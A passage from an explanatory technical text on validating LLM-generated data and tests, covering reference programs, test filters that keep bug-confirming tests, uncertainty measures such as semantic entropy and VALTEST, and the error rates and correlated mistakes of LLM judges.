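Adding a second reference program takes little effort and improves the check. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, it reduced the apparent gain from mutation from 10.6–13.4 points to 3.6–4.3 points. But comparing outputs works only if the comparison recognises equivalent answers, such as 0.5 and 0.5000000000 when a task asks for a decimal number within a tolerance. In He and colleagues' dataset, a quarter of the tasks needed a special program to compare answers, for example because any order of the items in a list was correct. The model also wrote these comparison programs, so they can contain mistakes.

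Most software doesn't come with several independent versions, and the shop has only one refund system. It could ask a model to write a second one that is simple but slow, since speed doesn't matter when the program only has to supply expected outputs for small inputs. He et al. tried this on 165 contest tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a program that tries every possibility, and the pipeline ran it on small inputs to get the expected outputs. The resulting tests let 17.7% of wrong solutions pass, compared with 32.5% for an earlier method in which the model wrote the expected outputs itself. Both sets of tests wrongly rejected between 2% and 3% of correct solutions. The two sets also contained different inputs, which may explain part of the improvement.

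Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe TrickCatcher, which has a model write variants of the program under test from its code and its specification. If the program and its variants produce different outputs, the difference can point to a bug that the existing tests miss. But variants based on the same code may copy its bug, and then all the versions agree on the wrong answer.

### Tests kept because they pass

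Many test-generation tools keep the generated tests that the current program passes and discard or rewrite the rest. This removes many wrong tests, but it also removes every test that exposes a bug in the program.

*Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs* (Mathews and Nagappan, 2024) gives the example of a function called `find_sum` that mistakenly adds 1 to every sum. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, wrote a test for it that expects 1 plus 2 to be 4. A filter that keeps only tests that pass would accept this test and reject a correct test that expects 3.

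They then gave three tools 287 faulty programs written by students, each with a correct program for comparison. Copilot writes tests without running them. CoverAgent discards failing tests and prompts the model to avoid similar ones. CoverUp sends failing tests back to the model for repair. The table shows the results for the final test suites (each suite is the set of tests for one program).

| Tool | Final suites | Fail on the faulty program, pass on the correct one | Pass on the faulty program, fail on the correct one |
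|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 287 | 194 (67.6%) | 12 (4.2%) |
| CoverAgent | 287 | 0 | 171 (59.6%) |
| CoverUp | 91 | 0 | 62 (68.1%) |

The zeros follow from the design of the two filtering tools, which rejected 470 and 400 attempts that would have exposed a bug. The 68.1% in the last column is not the share of wrong tests, because a suite fails on the correct program if just one of its tests does. Another 66 of Copilot's suites failed on both programs, and some of those may also contain a test that confirms the bug. The gap between 4.2% and 68.1% therefore exaggerates the difference between the tools.

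The same thing happened with real software. From 2016 to 2019, the Python mathematics library SymPy had the wrong Morse code for the digit 1. When Mathews and Nagappan ran CoverAgent and CoverUp on the faulty version, both tools discarded the tests that encoded that digit.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, cite that study and count individual tests instead of suites. They had 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok-4, write tests for 318 Java methods affected by 233 real bugs. They ran every test on both the faulty and the corrected code.

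| Test result | Faulty code in the prompt | Corrected code in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Exposes the bug | 2.98% | 8.51% |
| Confirms the bug | 3.84% | 0.46% |

Of the tests that passed on the faulty code, 6.23% asserted the buggy behavior as correct and so failed on the corrected code. The other 93.77% passed on both versions, because most inputs don't trigger the bug. Huang and colleagues had earlier counted every test that passes on faulty code as misled, which by these figures overstates the number of misled tests about sixteenfold.

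A filter that keeps only the tests that pass would leave a suite in which most tests are right but none can reveal a bug already in the program. Such a suite is useful for regression testing, which checks whether a later change alters what the program does, but not for finding existing bugs.

Keeping the failing tests instead means keeping mostly invalid ones. On average, each model wrote about 1,360 tests that failed on the faulty code, and only about one in 13 exposed the bug. The rest also failed on the corrected code. Every method in this experiment had a known bug, so an even smaller share of failures would expose a bug in ordinary code.

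Zhao and colleagues got better tests by taking the faulty code out of the prompt. A model first reads the code and describes what the method is meant to do, then writes tests from the description alone. This raised the number of methods with at least one test that exposed the bug from 45 to 73 on average. The number was only 52 when the prompt included both the code and the description. Removing the code helped even without a description, raising the number to 55 when the models saw only the surrounding class.

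However, the description comes from the faulty code and can repeat its mistake. Even with this method, 2.69% of the tests confirmed the bug. A requirement written before the code existed, such as the shop's 30-day rule, doesn't have this weakness.

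## Does the generator's own uncertainty reveal its faults?

Many fields have no list to check entries against and no program to run as a test. Evidence can still come from the generator, through the probability it gave to each token and whether it writes the same thing when it gets the same prompt again. A model that has learned a fact usually puts most of its probability on one answer, while a model that is guessing tends to spread it over several. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday in three attempts, so anyone could tell that at least two were wrong without knowing the right one.

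### Token probability and perplexity

Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text. This number shrinks as the text gets longer, so a long record would look doubtful because of its length alone. The usual correction for a text of *L* tokens is the geometric mean:

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_L)^(1/*L*)

Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If every token had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2, as if the model had chosen between two equally likely tokens at each step.

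Averaging across tokens can hide low confidence in the one token that matters. Suppose a ticket has 60 tokens, and the generator gives the sentiment label a probability of 0.4 and each of the other 59 tokens a probability of 0.95. The ticket's perplexity is 1.07, compared with 1.05 if the label also had a probability of 0.95. Some methods therefore use the lowest token probability in the record instead.

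*Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared such scores on programs written by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three smaller models. It measured AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct program above a randomly chosen faulty one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's Python programs, the geometric mean of the token probabilities reached 0.58 and the lowest token probability reached 0.76. For its database queries, they reached only 0.53 and 0.60.

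### Agreement and semantic entropy

Self-consistency means sampling several answers to the same prompt and taking the most common one. The share of samples that agree can also serve as a confidence score. This works for numbers and labels, but agreement is harder to measure between sentences, which can mean the same thing in different words.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by comparing meanings:

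1. The model answers the same prompt several times, typically ten.
2. A second model sorts the answers into clusters. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. A program computes the probability *p*(*C*) of each cluster *C*. The simplest estimate is the cluster's share of the samples.
4. The semantic entropy is *H* = −Σ *p*(*C*) ln *p*(*C*), summed over all clusters.

Suppose a model has to give the expected decision for a refund request, and ten samples come out in one of these ways:

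| Samples | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 "reject", 3 "accept", 2 "ask a manager" | −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) | 1.03 |
| 10 "reject" | −(1 × ln 1) | 0 |
| 10 different answers | −10 × (0.1 ln 0.1) | 2.30 |

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 30 combinations of question set and model, using LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.69 for entropy without clustering.

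The result depends on the clustering. In one of their examples, the answers "1998" and "1 October 1998" landed in different clusters, so a correct answer looked doubtful. With code, Bouchard and colleagues found that the usual clustering model put nearly all programs in one cluster whether or not they did the same thing, which left semantic entropy close to chance in 14 of 15 combinations of model and language. When they instead asked a language model whether two programs would behave identically, AUROC rose to 0.83–0.86 for Python and 0.63–0.70 for Java. Five extra samples per program gave most of the benefit of ten.

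### VALTEST: predicting which tests are valid

VALTEST applies these ideas to generated tests. Taherkhani, Shin and colleagues began the work in *Toward Automated Validation of Language Model Synthesized Test Cases using Semantic Entropy* (2024), and *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) lists a version rebuilt around semantic entropy as a 2026 journal article. VALTEST measures entropy over the possible next tokens in a single attempt, and only for the tokens that carry the test's meaning. The term "semantic entropy" is misleading here because VALTEST doesn't resample or cluster anything.

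In VALTEST, a model first writes 10 to 20 tests for a function from its description, and the five most likely candidates for each token are stored with their probabilities. VALTEST uses these probabilities to compute the entropy of each token in the function's input and expected output, ignoring punctuation. It then takes the mean, maximum, minimum, sum and variance of the entropies, separately for the input and the output. A classifier learns to predict from these ten numbers whether a test is valid. Its training labels come from running tests on a correct solution, but once trained, the classifier needs neither the code nor another call to the model.

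In one example, GPT-4o wrote four tests for a function that finds the largest container between vertical lines. The two valid tests had entropies of 0.1 and 0 at the expected output. The two invalid tests, which expected 8 instead of 20 and 18 instead of 25, had entropies of 1.3 and 2.

The main experiment used three sets of Python problems (HumanEval, LeetCode and MBPP) and four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B). The table gives averages over the models. The last column is the mutation score, the share of small planted faults that the tests catch.

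| Problems | Valid tests before | Valid tests after | Tests kept | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 76% | 88% | 63% | 84% → 78% |
| LeetCode | 62% | 87% | 47% | 83% → 80% |
| MBPP | 62% | 75% | 34% | 79% → 72% |

Taherkhani and colleagues report gains of 8 to 29 percentage points. Llama had both the smallest gain, from 53% to 61% on MBPP, and the largest, from 46% to 75% on LeetCode. Training the classifier on two problem sets and applying it to the third worked about as well as training it on the third set itself.

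The filter also discards many good tests. By a rough calculation from the published counts, it removed about 85% of GPT-4o's invalid LeetCode tests and 22% of the valid ones. For Llama, it removed about 90% of the invalid tests and about two-thirds of the valid ones. That may be acceptable when new tests are easy to generate, as long as the discarded tests aren't the difficult ones. The lower mutation scores suggest that some of the discarded tests were useful.

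In the main experiment, VALTEST dropped the rejected tests. If fewer than three tests for a function passed, it kept the three with the best scores. In another experiment, GPT-4o reasoned through each rejected test step by step and corrected it if necessary. With the corrected tests added back, 85% of the LeetCode tests were valid, compared with 94% after filtering alone and 75% at the start. The mutation score rose to 88%, higher than before any filtering. Correction had a similar effect on the other two problem sets.

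Most of the signal comes from the expected output. For GPT-4o on MBPP, using the input's entropies alone raised validity from 70% to 72%, using the output's alone raised it to 83%, and using both barely improved on that. This fits a manual analysis in *Nexus* (2025), in which about 80% or more of GPT-4.1-nano's incorrect tests on seven benchmarks had a wrong expected output rather than a wrong input.

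VALTEST caught 66% of GPT-4o's 522 invalid tests on HumanEval. One test it missed checked that an empty string contains no vowels. The test counted as invalid because the reference solution crashes on an empty string, a case the description doesn't mention. GPT-4o had no reason to be uncertain, and the fault is arguably in the solution. A test counts as valid here if it passes on one reference program, so a test with a forbidden input can also count as valid, as in the averaging task with n = 0.

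Later work suggests that choosing tokens by their role in the test matters more than choosing them by high entropy. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes classifiers that use a model's internal activations to predict whether a program is correct. The classifiers never performed better when restricted to high-entropy tokens than when they used only the single most informative token.

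### Combining scores with a limit on false alarms

Deciding whether to reject a record with an entropy of 1.03 requires a threshold. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, set the threshold using scores from prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. They also combine several scores because the best one differs between models and datasets.

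For each score, the method counts how many of *n* correctly answered calibration prompts score at least as high as the new prompt. The p-value is this count plus 1, divided by *n* plus 1. If 19 of 1,000 calibration prompts score at least as high, the p-value is 20/1,001, or about 0.02, so a score this high is rare among correct answers.

Testing four scores gives a good answer four chances to look bad, so the thresholds have to be stricter. For a false alarm rate of 10%, and leaving out a small safety margin, the method raises an alarm if the smallest p-value is at most 0.012, the second smallest at most 0.024, the third smallest at most 0.036, or the largest at most 0.048. One very unusual score or several moderately unusual ones can therefore raise an alarm.

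The method is guaranteed, with high probability over the choice of calibration prompts, to flag at most 10% of good answers. This holds only if the calibration set is large enough, its labels are right, and future good answers resemble the ones in it. For example, if a shop calibrates the method on complaints about lamps, the guarantee doesn't cover complaints about delivery.

The experiments don't fully meet these conditions. Li and colleagues label an answer correct if its wording overlaps enough with a reference answer, which can misjudge a paraphrase. They say their 1,000 calibration prompts are too few for a strong guarantee, and they chose the thresholds empirically to reach the 10% rate. At that rate, the combined method detected 57% to 71% of the prompts labelled as hallucinated on CoQA's questions about passages, and 82% to 91% on TriviaQA's trivia questions. It was the best method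 in only three of eight cases but never the worst. Lexical similarity, which compares the wording of the samples, was the best single score for two models on CoQA but detected as little as 30% on TriviaQA.

A limit on false alarms also doesn't guarantee any level of recall. All four scores measure how much the same 20 samples differ, so if all 20 repeat the same mistake, the combination misses it too.

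Weights fitted to combine several signals may not transfer either. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) fitted a combination of six signals on one set of mathematics problems. On four other benchmarks, the combination did no better on average than agreement between samples alone. For Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the answer token was a sign of a correct answer when the model's reasoning mode was off, but of a wrong answer when it was on. A pipeline that changes this setting therefore has to be recalibrated.

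### When every sample is wrong in the same way

A model that misreads "within 30 days" as "fewer than 30 days" may reject a refund on day 30 in all ten samples. The semantic entropy is then zero, the same as for ten correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues' method targets wrong answers that change from one attempt to the next, and they say it isn't meant for consistent errors like this one.

Consistent errors are common enough to matter. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that in about 12% of Llama 3 8B's hallucinations on a question set, the model gave the same answer all ten times. According to *Semantic Energy* (2025), nearly half of the unanimous answers in some datasets are wrong.

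*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples. Semantic entropy detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for other errors. This drop follows almost by definition, since answers that don't vary have no entropy. Token probability also detected the repeated errors less well, which is more informative. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, for example, its AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.63. Larger models made fewer errors overall, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

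Reasoning can make errors more uniform. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, keeping everything else about each model the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 32-billion-parameter model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, and agreement between answers remained a good signal overall, with an AUROC above 0.9 on those problems.

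A model's internal activations hold some information that its answers don't. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small model whose samples agree on a wrong answer to a mathematics question while its internal state resembles that of an uncertain model. Classifiers that Tan and colleagues trained on such states scored 0.75 to 0.86 on consistent errors when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. Training these classifiers requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which commercial providers rarely give. A second model may also help detect consistent errors, since different models often make different ones.

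### When disagreement is wanted

If the shop asks for a complaint ten times and gets ten different complaints, the semantic entropy is 2.30, the highest possible value for ten samples. Nothing is wrong with these complaints, but a filter that rejected high entropy would favour complaints that the generator repeats. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, use the same formula to measure creativity. On practical problems with many possible solutions, it matched people's judgements of which model had the broader range of ideas better than four other diversity measures did.

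*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests the detectors on questions that have one correct answer and on versions that accept any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." Across five models, all 16 uncertainty methods did worse when several answers were correct. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is ideal, semantic entropy's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and perplexity's from 0.56 to 0.37.

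Vague questions make uncertainty scores too low, because a model often uses only one reading of the question. A vague specification can therefore produce records that look certain but are based on a misreading.

In fiction, the generator's uncertainty is still a weak sign of faults. *Lost in Stories* (2026) reports that passages contradicting the rest of a generated story had 12% to 19% higher token entropy than the stories as a whole. This difference could help a team decide which passages to read first, but it is too small to justify rejecting a passage.

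### Which fields to check

Disagreement is evidence of a fault only where the specification, a source or the rest of the record fixes the answer.

| Field of the refund ticket | Does disagreement suggest a fault? |
|---|---|
| Expected decision for given dates | Yes, because the 30-day rule fixes it |
| Sentiment of a given quote | Yes, unless the quote itself is mixed |
| A detail taken from a recorded call | Yes, because the recording fixes it |
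| Wattage of a given lamp | Yes, though a data sheet is better evidence |
| Product, if any in the catalogue will do | No |
| Wording of the complaint | No |

If the pipeline regenerates the whole ticket, the quote changes each time, and different quotes rightly get different sentiments. The pipeline should therefore keep the rest of the ticket fixed and resample only the field being checked. Farquhar and colleagues do something similar with biographies. They split a biography into separate claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and sample new answers.

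Constrained decoding can create false agreement in these fields. Suppose the model gives "frustrated" a probability of 90%, "negative" 9% and "positive" 1%, and the schema allows only the last two. Masking "frustrated" raises "negative" to 90%, so about nine in ten samples will agree on it. The original probabilities show that the schema excluded the model's most likely answer, so the pipeline should log them before the engine applies the mask.

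## Can another language model find the faults?

If the generator labels an angry complaint "positive" with high confidence, its own uncertainty won't reveal the mistake, but a second model might catch it. Many pipelines therefore use a model judge, which is a language model that rates, verifies or rejects records. A judge can assess meaning, which a schema check can't, and it needs no catalogue or running program. But it was trained on much the same kind of text as the generator, so it may accept the same mistakes.

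### How a judge filters records

In the simplest filter, a language model rates each record, and records below a threshold are dropped. In *DKL* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B rated question-answer pairs from 1 to 10 for accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness, and the pipeline kept only those rated 10. This removed about 71% of the pairs that people had found ill-formed and shrank the two datasets by 26% and 32%.

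A forced-choice filter has the judge pick between options instead of giving a score. For example, the judge might read a complaint and choose "positive" or "negative", and the pipeline flags the complaint if that choice differs from the complaint's label.

A checklist, often called a rubric, splits the decision into separate questions, such as whether the quote fits the sentiment and whether the complaint is about the product named on the ticket. The answers show why a record failed, but the list covers only faults that someone thought of.

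A panel combines several judges, and the result depends heavily on the voting rule. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026), a project that generates extra training examples for a classifier, kept an example only if every judge accepted it. It reports that 16,147 examples survived one judge and 6,438 survived three, a 60% reduction, while accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.1%.

### Why high agreement can hide low recall

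If 50 of 1,000 tickets are bad, a judge that accepts every ticket agrees with a perfect human reader on 95% of them but catches none of the bad ones. Real judges can also have high agreement while catching very few bad tickets.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, studied comments that six models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Human experts labelled each comment valid or invalid, and 14 models, the newest of which was Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the same comments. Most of these judges approved more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias.

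Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A judge that approved 96% of the valid comments and rejected 25% of the invalid ones would agree with the experts on about 91% of all comments, while a judge that approved every comment would agree with them on about 92.5%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but it also rejected 16% of the valid ones, more than any other judge. Voting helped only a little. No voting rule could have caught the 26% of invalid comments that all 14 judges missed. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid comments. Rejecting a comment when at least four judges objected raised this to 30.9%, but also rejected 4.5% of the valid comments. In 1,000 comments, that rule would reject about 65, of which 23 would be invalid and 42 valid.

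Teams sometimes check a judge only against another model. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), GLM-5.2, the judge that filtered the training data, agreed with GPT-6 Sol on 91 of 100 sampled records. This suggests that switching between those two models would change few decisions. The agreement rate doesn't show how many bad records the filter catches, because a bad record that both models accept counts as agreement.

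### When judges check a language test

The most careful comparison of judges with people comes from language tests. Each item is a pair of sentences, one meant to be acceptable and the other not, and a language model passes if it gives the acceptable one a higher probability. Some pairs are bad because native speakers disagree with the author about which sentences are acceptable.

Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, used two sets of minimal pairs that include every individual human vote. The English set has 348 pairs, each judged by about 20 people, and the Quebec French set has 1,693 pairs, each judged by 12. Tang and Qu count a label as rejected if at most half of the people chose the intended sentence, which happened for 19 English and 112 French pairs.

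Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna then checked every pair in two ways. In forced choice, each model picked the better sentence, and the pair was flagged if it picked the unintended one. In rating mode, each model scored each sentence from 1 to 5 without seeing the other, and the pair was flagged unless the intended sentence scored higher. The panel result was the majority vote of the three models' forced choices.

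Tang and Qu compared these judges with people by drawing one, three or five of the human voters at random and scoring both them and the models against the votes of the remaining people. They repeated this 1,000 times. The table shows the English results.

| Who checks the pairs | Rejected labels caught (recall) | Flags that were right (precision) | Agreement with the remaining people |
|---|---|---|---|
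| One person | 47% | 16% | 86.9% |
| Majority of five people | 44% | 32% | 93.4% |
| One model, forced choice | 9–20% | 21–36% | 93.7–95.3% |
| Panel of three models | 11% | 29% | 94.9% |
| One model, rating | 38–52% | 9–19% | 81.2–90.1% |

The forced-choice models scored higher than five people on agreement but far lower than one person on recall. They nearly always sided with the test's authors, who are nearly always right, so their agreement was high even though they missed faults.

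The English recall figures are uncertain because the set has only 19 rejected pairs, so 9% is fewer than two pairs and 20% is about four. The French set has more rejected pairs and a smaller gap. Forced-choice models caught 38–46% of them, and one person caught 50%. Rating caught 68–75% there, but at most 18% of its flags were right. Tang and Qu later tried a third prompt, in which they showed the model the intended label and asked whether most native speakers would agree with it. On the English set, this raised recall to 28–40% but lowered precision to 10–19%.

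### What a judge removes by mistake

Tang and Qu also asked whether the good pairs that a judge wrongly flags differ from the rest. They gave the test to ten open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and used Gemini's ratings, fixed in advance, as the main filter. Among pairs whose labels people supported, the tested models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on the pairs that the filter flagged than on those it accepted. Accuracy was lower on the flagged pairs in all 70 combinations of tested model and judge.

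In one French pair, for example, the sentences differ only in a noun, which is "copinages" in the intended sentence and the English loanword "plugs" in the other. Of the Quebec judges, 92% chose "copinages". Six of the seven automatic checks flagged the pair, and only two of the ten tested models got it right. Deleting it would make the test easier by removing a question that most models get wrong but most people answer correctly.

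Deleting every flagged pair raised the tested models' average score by 5.6 points, whereas deleting the same number of pairs at random didn't change it. On the French set, the filter removed 426 pairs, but people had rejected only 85 of them, and it kept 27 pairs that people had rejected. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, so the damage is mainly to absolute scores.

Pairs that a single person flagged were also harder for models, by 13.7 points, so part of the 18.9-point gap reflects ordinary difficulty. But the gap was larger for each of the seven automatic checks than for one person. Tang and Qu repeated the experiment on a Dutch set, with all choices fixed beforehand, and found a gap of 13.4 points and an extra gain in scores of 1.6 points, though the comparison with a single person was less clear.

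Their explanation is that judges and tested models have learned from similar text and so prefer the same sentences, but the experiment doesn't test this. A rejected label can also reflect dialect rather than a mistake. Generating a benchmark with one model and cleaning it with another is still clearly risky in practice.

### Detection rates by type of fault

Some faults are harder for models to find than others. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, planted errors in factual passages and in records of agents at work, then asked 14 models to find them. The models included Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, both since superseded by newer versions. The table shows the average recall.

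| Planted fault | Recall |
|---|---|
| Obvious factual error, such as an Israeli band that becomes Norwegian | 87.5% |
| Moderate error, such as Hindi television that becomes Marathi | 76.7% |
| Subtle error, such as a catalogue number that is off by one | 81.6% |
| Agent misreads the result of a tool | 83.9% |
| Agent calls a tool wrongly | 82.4% |
| Agent builds its plan on an unsupported assumption | 73.3% |

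These rates are much higher than those Jain and colleagues found, but the models also raised more false alarms. On the factual passages, their average accuracy was only about 65%, though the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached about 85%. Since half of the passages contained no error, the models must have wrongly flagged roughly half of the clean ones on average. On the Chinese agent records, 13 of the 14 models scored between 45% and 55%, which is close to guessing.

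Locating an error was harder for the models than detecting that a passage contained one. On passages with moderate errors, they averaged 39.5% for locating the wrong words, where 100% means marking every wrong phrase and nothing else. A pipeline that sends the judge's feedback to the generator for repair may therefore change words that were correct.

The models could also answer "uncertain", and whether a filter works can depend on how the pipeline treats that answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" for 93% of the English descriptions of invented people, places and customs, and flagged almost all of the rest. A filter that drops only flagged records would keep that 93%, while one that also drops uncertain records would remove nearly all of the invented descriptions. The stricter filter would also remove some good records, since the same model was uncertain about 17% of the English passages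 on real subjects.

In the clinician's audit of 60 medical items for *MeditronFO*, each judge found three of six factual errors and one of four hallucinations. These counts are too small to estimate recall precisely. A standard 95% interval runs from 12% to 88% for the factual errors and from 1% to 81% for the hallucinations.

A screen with a looser rule for rejection did better on the same items. It rejected an item if the judge gave it a negative score on any of five clinical criteria. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge, it rejected nine of the ten items that the clinician had rejected, but also 17 of the 50 that the clinician had accepted. With Gemma-4-31B, it rejected eight of the ten and 11 of the 50.

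### How many faults remain

Let *p* be the share of bad records before filtering, *r* the judge's recall and *f* its false alarm rate. The judge leaves *p*(1 − *r*) bad records and (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) good ones, so the share of bad records after filtering is

*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose 100 of 1,000 tickets are bad, and a judge has a recall of 50% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The table shows what remains after one judge, and after a second with the same rates.

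| Filter | Bad tickets left | Good tickets left | Share that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One judge | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |
| Two judges with independent errors | 25 | 812 | 3.0% |
| Two judges with identical errors | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |

A team that doesn't know *p* can estimate it from the share of records that the judge flags, which should equal *pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*. Solving for *p* gives

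*p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

In the example, the judge flags 50 bad and 45 good tickets, or 9.5% of the total, and the formula gives (9.5% − 5%) / 45%, which is 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an equivalent formula for the share of good answers. The values of *r* and *f* have to come from records that people have labelled. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the estimate becomes unstable when the judge barely separates good from bad. If *r* is 15% and *f* is 5%, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share moves the estimate of *p* by ten percentage points.

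The correction that Jain and colleagues propose works on this principle. It jointly estimates the quality of 14 generators and the two error rates of each of 14 judges, using human labels for some of the generators. With five labelled generators, its largest error in estimating the share of valid comments was 1.2 points. The largest error was 2.8 points for their best voting rule and 17.6 for the worst single judge. Without any human labels, the correction was off by up to 15.8 points.

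The method corrects only the count of bad examples, so a team would learn that about 5% of its filtered tickets are bad, but not which ones. It also assumes that a judge is equally reliable on every generator's output.

### Do different judges make different mistakes?

A second language model may miss the same faults as the first, because models tend to make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

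Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. The judge overrated models weaker than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and it overrated models from its own company the most. A judge may therefore be more lenient with some generators than with others.

Judges of a different design may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared Jev, a system that returns only probabilities for the permitted answers, with three language models that reason before they answer (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). All four graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts against rubrics that people had already applied.

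Rao and Callison-Burch compared the 84 errors about which Jev was most confident with the language models' 252 verdicts on the same questions. In 96.0% of those verdicts, the language model gave the same wrong answer as Jev. If the errors were independent, the expected rate would be 50.3%, after allowing for the judges' shared tendency to grade low. For a second system of Jev's kind, the observed rate was 86.5% and the expected rate was 47.9%. Pooling the judges' votes never clearly beat the best single judge.

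Some of these errors may be defensible readings that the judges agreed on. Of the 72 errors from sets with several human raters, 62 were on questions where the raters disagreed. These questions are also more subjective than, for example, whether a refund date follows a purchase date.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the panel is worth

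*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel worth 2.2 votes. It was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member on 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The items included many on which people disagree, so error rates on plainer questions should be lower.

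If the two judges in the ticket example had errors correlated at 0.39, for both missed faults and false alarms, about 4.0% of the remaining tickets would be bad. That is roughly halfway between the rate if their errors were independent and the rate if they were identical.

Adding more judges to such a panel soon stops helping. On the same kind of task, Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth only about two votes by this measure. Choosing judges for their differences helped. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the strongest models with weaker ones raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, because the strong models had mostly duplicated one another's judgments.

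The evidence is mixed on whether a judge from another company is enough. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) found that models from different families disagreed on legal questions 17.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for models from the same family. But *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that the errors of a Gemma and a Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. In that experiment, it helped to pair a model that tended to withhold a verdict with one that gave verdicts readily. The experiment covered only six set-ups, so a team would do better to measure how often two judges miss the same faults in its own labelled records.

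### Where judges do well

Language models are cheap to use as judges. The three in Rao and Callison-Burch's main experiment each gave about 5,000 verdicts, at a total cost of roughly $2 to $20 per model. Two finished in about 15 minutes, and the slowest took under two hours. Jev did the same work for six cents. No team of people could read that much for that price, so for a large dataset the realistic alternative is often not to check meaning at all.

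On some tasks, language models also match people or come close. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of models checked generated labels for products in an online shop. It caught 95.2% of the wrong labels, and 98.0% of its flags were right. *MeditronFO* used a model to judge which of two medical answers was better. On safety, where clinicians often disagree, the model agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

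A strict judge can make the accepted records very reliable if the team is willing to lose some good ones. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge 292 attempts to combine conflicting versions of a program. The judge accepted none of the roughly 110 attempts that people had rejected, but it also rejected about a third of the acceptable ones. As with the tests that VALTEST discards, the added reliability isn't worth the loss if the lost records are the difficult ones, as they were in Tang and Qu's language tests.

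The way people sample records for such a comparison can overstate the share of faults a judge catches. *RARE* (2026), which generates questions for testing search systems, had researchers check 240 items from each of two filters. The filters caught 89.6% and 83.6% of the items that the researchers failed. But each sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected items. If the better filter accepted 80% of all items, its recall over the whole dataset would be about 68%, because accepted items, which include the missed faults, would make up more of the dataset than of the sample. The samples do show directly that 6.7% of the items accepted by the better filter were bad, compared with 10% for the other.

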